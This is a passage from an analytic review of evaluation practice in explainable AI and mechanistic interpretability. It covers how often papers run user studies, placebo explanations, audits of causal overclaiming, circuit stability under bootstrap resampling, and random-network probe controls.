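The true rate in Scopus could still be below 11%. The database covers many fields, and researchers who apply an existing explanation method to, say, medical records may have less reason to run a user study than those who invent one. Reading a random 300 of the 18,001 unread papers would test this with fairly little work. If 11% of the unread papers had user studies, the sample should contain about 33 of them, and if the search had found every user study, it would contain none.

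The paper also overstates what the team knows about those unread papers. All 128 human studies came from papers that mention humans, yet the paper claims that fewer than eight in every 1,000 XAI papers that don't explicitly mention humans provide empirical validation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article about the research, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, presents this as a finding about "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", as though the team had examined such a group. The article also quotes Suh as saying the team had expected a rate of 30% or 40%. The result was so far below that, and below the earlier counts, that the team had good reason to test the search before publishing the number.

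The 54% also needs care, because the search terms Suh and colleagues used pick out words about testing and feedback, which are different from claims that an explanation helps people. Some of the 109 papers without a human study, for example, had used data from people to train a model, and a phrase like "human feedback" could have brought them into the set. Suh and colleagues nevertheless describe the 253 papers as making "claims about humans" and conclude that nearly half of the papers that directly claim human explainability never test it.

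### Why the counts don't form a trend

| Count | Papers in the denominator | How the team found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 articles from a reading list, published up to 2017 | Read the articles | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced a method, 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the main text of every paper | About 20% |
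| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus, about the past decade | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | About 600 papers, three conferences, 2023–2024 | Asked a language model about every paper | 11% |

The rates differ because the teams counted different things and divided by different totals. They therefore don't show a trend, although in order of publication they may look like evidence that user studies almost disappeared and then partly recovered.

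The rate in the last row is about half the rate in the second, but differences in how the papers were selected could account for much of the gap. The 12 conferences in the second row include the three in the last, but the other nine include ACL and CVPR, where nearly 20% of interpretability papers claimed a user study in 2025. Nauta and colleagues also counted only papers that introduced a method, and they searched titles instead of abstracts. To find out whether the rate fell after 2020, someone could take the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers from the public list that Nauta and colleagues maintain and answer the newer survey's questions about each one.

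The number of XAI papers with user studies grew. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* lists six from 2018, 19 from 2019, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. But XAI research as a whole was also growing, and these figures cover only papers with user studies, so we can't tell from them whether the share of XAI papers with user studies rose.

### Did papers that cite the 2017 critique do better?

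Suh and colleagues also checked whether the article by Miller and colleagues had influenced anyone. Of the 253 papers, 11 cited it, and six of those (55%) ran a human evaluation, almost the same as the share overall (54%). The team concluded that even papers that point to the need for such evaluations don't carry them out.

Eleven papers are too few to show this. One different result would have moved the rate by nine percentage points, and the 95% interval around 6 of 11 runs from about 28% to 79%. Even if the true rate among such papers were 80%, a sample of 11 would show a statistically significant difference from 54% only about a third of the time.

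The test has another problem that a larger sample would not fix. It covers only the 253 papers whose abstracts already used words about human testing, so it misses any effect the critique had in persuading authors to run a user study and mention it in the abstract. It would be better to compare citing and non-citing papers across all 18,254, although authors who cite a plea for user studies may have been more interested in them to begin with.

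### What the user studies compare explanations with

Pičulin and colleagues also examined the design of the user studies in the 607 papers. They report in their abstract that most of the studies lack "reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations", and that the participants and settings usually bear little resemblance to real users and applications. The abstract gives no percentages, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether most studies lack every item on the list or at least one. Because the findings cover all 607 papers together, they can't show whether newer studies are better than older ones.

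Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many studies recruited college students to test explanations meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Some simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Others compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors or faulty logic. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of evaluations by medical practitioners, also found that reports often omit details such as the interface participants used and what they were paid, and that few test for statistical significance.

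The usual alternative to a bad baseline is no explanation at all. Suppose that one group of doctors sees a model's diagnoses with explanations and another group sees only the diagnoses. If the first group does better, the content of the explanations may have helped. But these doctors also had more to read, may have spent longer on each case, and may have trusted the system more simply because it gave reasons. A placebo explanation keeps most of these side effects and removes the useful content. With three groups, researchers can split the overall difference into two parts:

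useful − none = (useful − placebo) + (placebo − none)

The first part is the effect of the content, and the second is the effect of getting any explanation.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a study of this kind with online workers practising two chess tactics, the fork (an attack on two pieces at once) and the pin (in which a piece can't safely move because a more valuable one stands behind it). Each person had up to ten practice puzzles, then up to five test puzzles.

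When someone made a wrong move in practice, a computer assistant recommended the best one, but nobody got help during the test. The first group saw only the recommendation. The second also saw a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added no information. The third saw a useful explanation instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tested how people respond to explanations, not whether any XAI method can produce good ones.

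The score for each puzzle rewarded people for using few moves and little time:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

| Average score | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Useful − none | +0.007 | +0.019 |
| Placebo − none | +0.011 | −0.008 |
| Useful − placebo | −0.004 | +0.027 |

Two of these differences were statistically significant. The placebo group outperformed the no-explanation group during practice, and the useful-explanation group outperformed the placebo group on the test. Comparing explanations only with no explanation can therefore be misleading. A company that tested the placebo explanations this way during practice could have reported a significant benefit from sentences with no useful content.

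A placebo is not always harder to beat than no explanation. The placebo group had the lowest test scores, so the useful explanations had a bigger lead over placebos than over no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the placebos gave people confidence without teaching them anything. The main advantage of a placebo group is that it isolates the effect of an explanation's content, whether the other effects of receiving an explanation help or hurt.

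The study is fairly small, and Shymanski and colleagues describe their research as still in progress. They discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, taking more than five minutes or containing more than ten mistakes. These exclusions could have distorted the comparison if the explanations affected who gave up.

The participants' opinions were even less informative than their scores. In a survey at the end, 96 people rated their satisfaction and the quality of the assistant's explanations, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation, but the data did not support this. They had also predicted that placebos would satisfy people as much as useful explanations, and they treated the lack of a significant difference as support. But those two groups had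 only 32 and 35 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference for the useful explanations.

Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether placebo explanations persuade people. According to Shymanski and colleagues, a small 2019 experiment by Eiband and others found that placebo explanations in a nutrition app increased people's trust about as much as real ones. In the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations generally improved how well people felt they understood a model, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output. This pattern could arise because explanations often reassure people without informing them, or because the tests of understanding are too hard or too noisy.

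Studies that measure performance on real tasks can give less encouraging results. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) found that popular, general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the kinds of tasks that had motivated those methods. It also reported that the user studies took a lot of time, which may help explain why so many authors run only a short survey.

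### Does every paper need a user study?

Suh and colleagues regard human testing as the gold standard for any claim that a method is explainable. They compare an untested explanation to a signal that nobody has confirmed receiving, and to a drug sold without clinical trials because the biology looks convincing. Pičulin and colleagues likewise argue that user studies are key to judging the value of explanations, because XAI ultimately exists to meet society's needs.

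The main objection to user studies is that people are poor judges of faithfulness. Suppose a model recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful explanation would highlight the water, but participants might reject it because they expected the boat to be highlighted. Nauta and colleagues cite several researchers who warn that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that more closely reflect what the network does. This objection is strong against studies that ask people which explanation they prefer, but weaker against studies that ask them to predict what the model will do, because an explanation that highlights the water would help them predict that the model will miss a boat on a trailer.

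Other objections are practical. Nauta and colleagues report concerns that online workers are badly paid and that user studies are rarely replicable or comparable. A small change in a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could assess. Testing an idea too early may end work on it before its developers have worked out the details. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted numerical measures for immature methods, but thought these measures worked best once user studies had confirmed that people can understand that general kind of explanation.

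Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, separate an explanation system into its technical building blocks, the explanations users see, and the process of communicating them. They consider user studies invaluable for judging how a system presents and delivers explanations, but want researchers to validate the technical parts separately. On this view, a paper about a faster way to calculate which pixels influenced a model's output could reasonably test only the calculation, as long as its authors don't claim that doctors will make better decisions with it.

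Even the critics accept that some papers don't need a user study. Miller and colleagues explicitly reject requiring one in every paper and accept measures without people as valid, especially in early development. Suh and colleagues make an exception for work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries or understand a system's mechanisms. If researchers state the principle they found, experts can check it directly, and a survey of how understandable it seems would add little.

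The exception covers much of mechanistic interpretability, including Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small. Suh and colleagues assume that such work is a small minority of the field, but they didn't count it. Their assumption may hold for papers that use the term "explainable AI", which their search was designed to find, but not for the main machine-learning conferences, where about a quarter of the later papers Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed were mainly about mechanistic interpretability.

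Mechanistic papers can still make claims that need a user study. For example, to test a claim that a method will help safety auditors find hidden faults, researchers need to give some auditors the method and others a simpler tool, then count the faults each group finds.

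## Do mechanistic papers claim more than their experiments show?

Mechanistic papers often describe their findings in stronger causal language than their methods support, but estimates of how often depend heavily on who rates the claims. In the most detailed audit, about half of 185 claims went beyond what their methods supported. When seven language models applied the same rules to the same claims, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Two other audits examined whether papers state their assumptions and what types of evidence they use. None of the three audits compares years, so they can't show whether authors have become more careful.

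### Three claims about refusal

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that readers easily confuse. Its example is chatbots' refusal of some requests, such as for help with building a weapon. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which each level needs stronger evidence than the one below.

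The lowest level is correlation. Researchers could record one layer's activations on many prompts and train a probe to predict which prompts the model refuses. If the probe works, then

p(refusal | activations) ≠ p(refusal)

so the activations carry information about refusal. But the model may never use that information. An earlier layer might detect violent words, for example, and cause both the pattern that the probe picks up and, by a separate route, the refusal.

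The middle level is the effect of an intervention. Researchers overwrite the layer's activations with a chosen value and let the model finish its computation. If the refusal rate changes, then

p(refusal | do(activations = chosen value)) ≠ p(refusal)

where "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves. This establishes cause and effect for the prompts they tested. It doesn't establish that the same edit would stop a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

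Questions at the top level concern a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences.

Calling the layer "the refusal mechanism" implies that it is the only one. The intervention shows only that at least one set of components can change refusal, and other sets might do the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that a method for finding circuits may return one of many circuits that would work equally well, and that the method's random starting point can determine which one.

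*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that they could not be compared directly because they used different methods.

The wording of a claim matters even within one paper. When Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads in GPT-2 that normally copy the correct name, backup heads took over. "The circuit" they found could therefore mean only the heads that normally copy the name or all the heads that can.

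### Do papers state their assumptions?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state their identification assumptions, as economists do. These are the assumptions that must hold for the data to identify a causal effect. Economists often can't run an experiment, so they have to explain why their data support a causal claim. For example, someone who claims that a training scheme raised wages might assume that the people who enrolled were otherwise similar to those who did not.

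For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route through the model. For sparse autoencoders, it is that the learned features are the model's own units, not just one of many possible ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and others that casts doubt on the second assumption. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

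They picked ten papers for their relevance, from several venues and types of method, and one person coded each paper on four questions.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what supports it? | 0 explicit claims with a stated basis, 2 explicit claims without one, 8 implicit claims |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
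| Does the paper test whether the claim could be false? | 0 yes, 3 only check how sensitive the results are, 7 no |
| Does a validation score take the place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness score of 87%. Lin and Liu argue that a validation score like this measures what happened after an intervention but doesn't establish why. A patch might change the model's answer a great deal through a normally dormant pathway, and the score would be just as good.

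The questions about stated assumptions and validation scores overlap. The coding rules give a "yes" on the fourth question, about validation scores, when a paper treats a score as causal support "without a separate identification-assumption statement". None of the ten papers has a dedicated section for such a statement, so the answer depends mostly on whether a paper relies on a score and how many caveats it includes.

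### Do the descriptions match the original papers?

Lin and Liu describe two of the ten papers inaccurately, in ways that affect the results. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but the circuit has 26. They also write that Wang and colleagues never addressed possible parallel routes, a concern they credit to Makelov and colleagues. But Makelov and colleagues posted their paper a year after Wang and colleagues, who had already reported a related problem, the backup heads.

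The codes for the circuit paper also look too harsh. It gets a "no" for testing whether its claim could be false, although it reports a completeness test and that the circuit failed the hardest version. It gets a "yes" for letting a validation score replace assumptions, although it includes a warning that faithfulness alone isn't enough. Under the published coding rules, a caveat like this would normally earn a "partly". If both codes changed, one paper in ten would count as having tested its claim, and four would count as fully replacing assumptions with a validation score.

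According to Lin and Liu, Makelov and colleagues assumed that the direction they patched was the only cause of the effect. Their own paper warns against that assumption. It still received a "no" on the substitution question, so the error didn't count against it there.

The other eight codes may be right despite the two inaccurate descriptions. But only one person coded the sample, and with just ten papers, a few errors would make the result unreliable. Lin and Liu have released their evidence for each paper, so other researchers can challenge individual codes.

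The finding that no paper has a dedicated section on identification assumptions is probably right, but it mostly concerns format, because interpretability researchers had no convention of writing one. Wang and colleagues, for instance, discuss missing checks under the heading "Missing validations and caveats". The count of zero could still be a useful baseline if someone repeats the audit after the field adopts a convention, which Lin and Liu hope to bring about through conference checklists.

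### Thirty papers, coded from their abstracts

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, and again no dedicated sections were found. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year, not the main text, so they were almost certain to find no such sections whether or not the papers had them.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that they didn't code the full texts, and they defend using abstracts because readers see them first. This is a fair reason to study how authors advertise their work, but it can't justify Lin and Liu's statement, in a diagram of their results, that none of the 30 papers contains such a section. The abstract by Wang and colleagues mentions "remaining gaps" in understanding and three criteria that support the explanation, but not that the circuit failed its hardest completeness test.

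The coders found it difficult to apply the questions consistently.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Statement of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test of whether the claim could be false | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score in place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders agreed on 77% of the papers for the last question and disagreed about the other seven, so Lin and Liu report two totals. Under a strict rule, which settles each disagreement in the paper's favour, 19 of the 30 papers (63%) made the substitution. Under a permissive rule, which settles each disagreement against the paper, 26 (87%) did.

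Further coding made the results less certain. One of the two authors recoded 20 of the abstracts without seeing the earlier labels and found the substitution in 16. Another person coded all 30 and used "partly" much more often. That person's labels agreed with the strict results only weakly on substitution (kappa 0.25) and hardly better than chance on assumptions (0.08). Lin and Liu treat the disagreement about assumptions as support for their proposal, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise, but vague coding rules or short abstracts could also explain it.

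There is also a case against adopting the economists' convention in full. An interpretability researcher can intervene on the model directly and repeat the test as often as needed, so measuring the effect of an intervention requires few assumptions. Inferring from that effect how the model normally works is more doubtful. A short statement about that inference might be more useful than a long list of assumptions.

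Lin and Liu limit their demand to papers that use causal language, and they allow authors to avoid the demand by describing their findings in other terms. They also accept that some authors might fill the section with boilerplate. A later audit could therefore show improvement when authors had changed only their wording.

### Measuring the gap between method and claim

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues extracted 186 claims from 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. They scored each claim from 1 to 3 on the strength of its method and, separately, on the strength of its language. (A description of one data file gives the number of papers as 57, but the study's breakdown by type adds up to 50.)

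Probes and charts of attention patterns count as level 1, because the researcher only observes the model. Activation patching and other interventions count as level 2. Level 3 requires something like a proof that no other mechanism would do. On the language side, "correlates with" is level 1 and "mediates" is level 2, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" are level 3. The gap score is

gap = max(0, claim level − method level)

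so a cautious claim based on a strong method scores zero, not a negative number. These are the scores for the refusal example:

| Method | "Predicts refusal" (1) | "Influences refusal" (2) | "Encodes refusal" (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation patching (2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proof of uniqueness (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joshi and colleagues do not name the papers behind the gaps they found, but their rules can be applied to a known case. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that they found a circuit that "performs" indirect object identification. "Performs" is a level-3 word, but their main evidence comes from patching and from switching off heads, which are level 2, so the gap is 1. The caveats in the same introduction wouldn't lower the score, because Joshi and colleagues don't count qualifications elsewhere in a paper.

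Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one level, and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. The overall gap rate was 53.5% (95% interval about 44% to 63%). It fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" used as a name.

The rate was almost the same for claims in abstracts (53.3%) as for claims elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't appear to explain the strong language. The rate varied more by type of paper, from an average of 64% in 16 papers on circuit discovery to 35% in seven papers on practical applications, though seven papers are too few for a precise rate.

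The published figures also allow a partial split by method. A gap of two is possible only for a level-1 method, and 36 claims rested on such methods. At least 23 of those 36 (64%) therefore had a gap, compared with at most 76 (51%) of the roughly 150 claims that rested on interventions. The largest mismatches came from observational work that showed information could be read from the activations but claimed that the model represents it.

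### What the gap score can miss

Those 36 and 150 claims make up the whole sample, so no claim rested on a level-3 method. Every claim worded at level 3 therefore counted as a gap, however good the experiments were. The score is close to a count of strong verbs, plus a few cases in which authors drew causal conclusions from correlations.

Joshi and colleagues also treat the word "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules put it at level 3, but their checklist for authors, in the same appendix, lists "X encodes Y" as a claim that needs only level-1 evidence. A paper that used a probe and wrote "encodes" would have a gap of two levels under the coding rules and none under the checklist. They acknowledge that many researchers use the word informally to mean that a probe can read the information.

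Claims of uniqueness raise a similar difficulty. Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" isn't a mismatch between levels of the ladder, because the problem is that the evidence is consistent with several answers. The pilot still scores it as a gap of one level. The top level of the ladder also covers what would have happened for one particular prompt, which researchers can find out by rerunning the model on that prompt with different activations. Patching does this, yet it gets a score of 2.

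The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of annotations with human oversight. The team had 43 claims checked against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. Most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but two claims had the wrong method score.

Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then scored all 186 claims separately.

| Model | Claims with a gap |
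|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

The average is 51%, close to the main result, but all seven agreed on whether there was a gap for only 47.8% of the claims. Agreement on the language scores was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two coders. Joshi and colleagues had decided in advance that it should exceed 0.6. The rate from Claude Opus 4.5 also fell by nearly 12 percentage points between the main annotation, when it had search tools and human guidance, and the rerun with a fixed prompt. The published interval of 44% to 63% includes the uncertainty from sampling papers but not this uncertainty about the annotator.

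A finding can still be correct when the paper's claim is scored as a gap. One anonymous paper in the pilot was scored this way because it claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that the field's results are untrustworthy. They are concerned about what a policymaker might conclude from skimming an abstract.

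Joshi and colleagues did not report whether claims with larger gaps fail more often when other researchers repeat the work. They searched for replications and recorded whether each had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, but published no totals. Their analysis script includes the relevant comparison, but that code is disabled. Until someone reports the result, the gap score measures wording and has no known connection to reliability.

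### What kinds of evidence do findings rest on?

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about existing AI models from papers accepted at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. It reports that most of the papers rely on correlational evidence and only a minority intervene on the model, which it calls concerning.

*Modelpedia* defines "correlational" unusually broadly, however, to include any measurement that researchers compare across models, layers or conditions without changing anything inside the model. Suppose researchers randomly shuffle the answer options in a multiple-choice exam and a model's accuracy falls. *Modelpedia* would classify this evidence as correlational, even though it comes from a controlled experiment on the model's input and supports a causal conclusion about the effect of the order.

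The catalogue also includes research outside interpretability. One entry reports that GPT-4 shares people's preference for style over accuracy when it judges answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can patch GPT-4's activations, and almost none of the findings about closed models like this one involve interventions. The catalogue excludes claims about models that the authors trained themselves, which rules out many small models built for mechanistic study. Its mix of evidence could therefore differ a good deal from that in mechanistic papers.

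The selection process adds more uncertainty. A keyword score picked out 972 papers, adding points for terms like "activation patching" and deducting them for phrases like "we propose". About 45% of these papers yielded no findings. A Qwen language model extracted the findings from the rest, and Claude Opus 5 checked them. The checker confirmed all 1,026 findings but disagreed with about 20% of the records on the key metric. Its confirmation of every finding could mean that the extraction was excellent or that the checker was lenient. A human check of a random sample would help distinguish the two, but the team reports none.

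Most findings in the catalogue involve a single model and a single dataset, though a few involve as many as 19 models or 11 datasets. These counts are per finding, and one paper can contribute up to five findings. A paper that tests four models and reports something different about each could therefore appear as four findings with one model each.

The team doesn't ask whether researchers overstated their evidence. A paper that reports only a correlation isn't overclaiming if it describes the result as a correlation. With narrower definitions, the catalogue could show how often researchers intervene on models, but someone would still need to compare the evidence with the claims, as Joshi and colleagues did.

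### Did criticism improve activation-patching papers?

One result in the 30-paper audit is tentative evidence that critiques influenced practice. Under the strict rule, two of seven activation-patching papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to a simpler causal model. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on illusions and failures partly explains the lower rate among the patching papers.

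This is plausible, because patching researchers had received specific warnings. Makelov and colleagues showed how a patch can mislead, and cited work from earlier in 2023 that had found other faults. One of these studies found that a method for editing facts could succeed even in parts of the model that did not seem to store the fact. The best-known challenges to sparse autoencoders came later, so earlier papers on sparse autoencoders had less criticism to address.

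But the samples are tiny, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 8% to 64% for patching and from 61% to 100% for sparse autoencoders. If both groups had the same underlying rate, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Five types of method give ten pairs to compare, though, so one such difference among them is less surprising.

The strict rule may have created some of the difference. Lin and Liu give separate figures for each type of method only under that rule. Under the permissive rule, four of the 30 papers avoided the substitution. At most four of the seven patching papers could be among them, so between three and seven patching papers made the substitution. If all seven did, the difference would disappear.

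The way Lin and Liu sorted the papers also matters. In their ten-paper audit, the only paper labelled "activation patching" is the critique by Makelov and colleagues. The circuit paper by Wang and colleagues, which uses patching throughout, is labelled "circuit discovery". If the larger sample follows the same pattern, some of the seven patching papers may be critiques or studies of the method. Researchers writing such papers would be careful about what a patch can show, and their caution wouldn't mean that ordinary users of patching had changed. The coders also knew each paper's type, which could have influenced their judgement.

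The pilot by Joshi and colleagues points in the opposite direction. They classed papers that mainly use activation patching as circuit discovery, and that group had the highest gap rate, at 64%. The two audits measure different things, so both results could be right. Researchers who use patching might include more caveats about their scores but still write that a circuit "performs" a task. Still, the pilot's result makes it harder to argue that criticism has made patching papers more careful in general.

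A proper test would compare patching papers from before and after the critiques, and all three teams already have some of the necessary data. Lin and Liu recorded the year of every paper, and Joshi and colleagues also have publication years, but neither team reported results by year. *Modelpedia* includes two editions of the same conference, which makes it the best basis for a comparison, but its published results come mainly from the 2025 edition.

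Even if Joshi and colleagues split their 50 papers into an older and a newer half, they could estimate the difference between the halves only to within about 19 percentage points, judging by the interval around their overall rate.

### One model or many?

Authors can also overreach by applying a conclusion to models they didn't test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) estimates that the vast majority of mechanistic work has covered three families of models, one for images and two for text. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most current work as tailored to a fixed task and model. Both papers give informed judgements about the literature rather than counts.

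Studying one model isn't a fault in itself. Wang and colleagues compare their work to research on model organisms, in which biologists study one species closely to learn about others. They also showed a limit of their claim when they looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, and reported that their account didn't fully carry over. A small set of heads again directly influenced the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names.

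Some parts of a finding may carry over from one model to another while others do not. Sean Trott tested this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. He looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token (a word or part of a word). At each of four model sizes, he compared nine versions that differed only in their random starting point.

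In all four sizes, this behaviour tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. It appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models. The location of the heads varied much more, so a claim about when such heads develop would have held fairly well from one model to another, but a claim about a particular layer often would not. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and he notes that this is not enough to establish what they do for the model.

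He proposes that researchers specify in what respect they expect a mechanism to recur. For example, it might have the same function in another model but appear in a different place or connect to different components. Joshi and colleagues suggest the simpler habit of including a line that states exactly what a claim applies to, such as GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement in English.

None of the three audits measured whether authors limit their claims to the models they tested. *Modelpedia* counts the models behind each finding but doesn't record how widely the authors apply it. The other two score causal language without comparing the models tested with those named in the conclusion. A coder could record both for each paper. A title about "language models" would then count as a mismatch if the experiments used only GPT-2 small, unless the abstract made the restriction clear.

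## Do papers report error bars and random controls?

No one seems to have published a count of how often interpretability papers report error bars, repeat their experiments or run the same analysis on a random network, so it is unclear whether these practices became more common between 2023 and 2026. Experiments show that the practices matter, because circuits can change considerably when researchers resample the prompts, and a standard analysis can find apparent signs of sentiment in a network that has learned nothing.

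The existing counts cover related questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't ask about error bars or random controls. *Modelpedia* counts the models and datasets behind each finding, but a result on one model and one dataset could come from one run or from 20. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) write that researchers seldom report circuits with uncertainty estimates, but they didn't count how many papers do.

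Counting how many papers report variability or uncertainty is feasible. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) did so for 46 papers on AI in surgery. Eighteen of them (39%) reported no measure of either, and only one gave confidence intervals. Of 21 papers that gave a standard deviation, 17 didn't explain how they had calculated it, so readers can't tell what varied.

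### How much do circuits change?

In a study posted in October 2025 and published at ICML 2026, Méloux and colleagues ask how much a circuit would change with different data. Their circuits are sets of connections between a model's components, and they treat each circuit as an estimate, like an average from an opinion poll. An automated method scores each connection with a form of activation patching, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

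Even when calculated exactly, the scores for GPT-2 small varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average. Exact calculation is slow, so researchers commonly use a fast approximation, which often gave a standard deviation larger than the average.

To see what this does to the circuits, the team used the bootstrap. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appeared twice and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

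J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The averages below cover GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

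Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. That is low for a claim that there is a single circuit, but far above chance. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections under the counting rules in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), so two random sets of 100 would usually share none.

The order of the rows is puzzling. Newly generated datasets also contain different sentences, so their circuits should vary at least as much as circuits from resamples of a single dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change, but this doesn't explain why circuits from new datasets are so similar. The paraphrasing row also omits one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement, where circuits from one of the Llama models gave a different output from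 the full model about three quarters of the time.

The method's settings also affected the result. The team ran seven versions of the method on the same data in that Llama model. On a task about comparing years, one version returned 10 connections and another 28, with only three in common. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so a researcher who had tried only one version could not have learned from its error rate that the other circuit existed. Part of the mismatch comes from the difference in size, since the overlap would be only 0.36 even if all 10 connections were among the 28.

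On indirect object identification, the seven circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this inaccurate explain little, so their instability is weak evidence that accurate circuits are unstable too. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure treats all connections equally. The most important connections could therefore be stable even if the others change.

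They recommend that researchers report the overlap and the variation in error across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and test how much the circuit depends on their settings. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, though their own bootstrap average is far below that.

### The same probe on a trained and a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for the false positives this produces, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

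*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard with Giada Dirupo, describes a similar result in BERT, an early language model. The team gave BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

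This can happen because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. The word "dreadful" produces different activations from "superb", so a probe can learn from labelled examples which activations go with bad reviews. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) had already reviewed several such results and advised researchers to compare a probe's score on a trained network with its score on random features.

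The control is to train the same kind of probe on both networks. The team did this for each layer of the trained BERT and for 20 copies with different random weights, using 1,000 sentences. For each layer, they calculated:

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + all random copies)

Suppose that guessing gets 50% right, the probe on the trained network gets 80%, and the probes on 20 random copies get between 70% and 78%, with an average of 74% (these scores are invented). No random copy matches the trained network, so p is 1/21, or 0.048. Training accounts for only six of the 30 percentage points by which the trained network's probe beats guessing. A probe can get the other 24 from words scrambled by a random copy. If one random copy had scored 81%, p would be 2/21, or 0.095, and the result would miss the usual 5% threshold.

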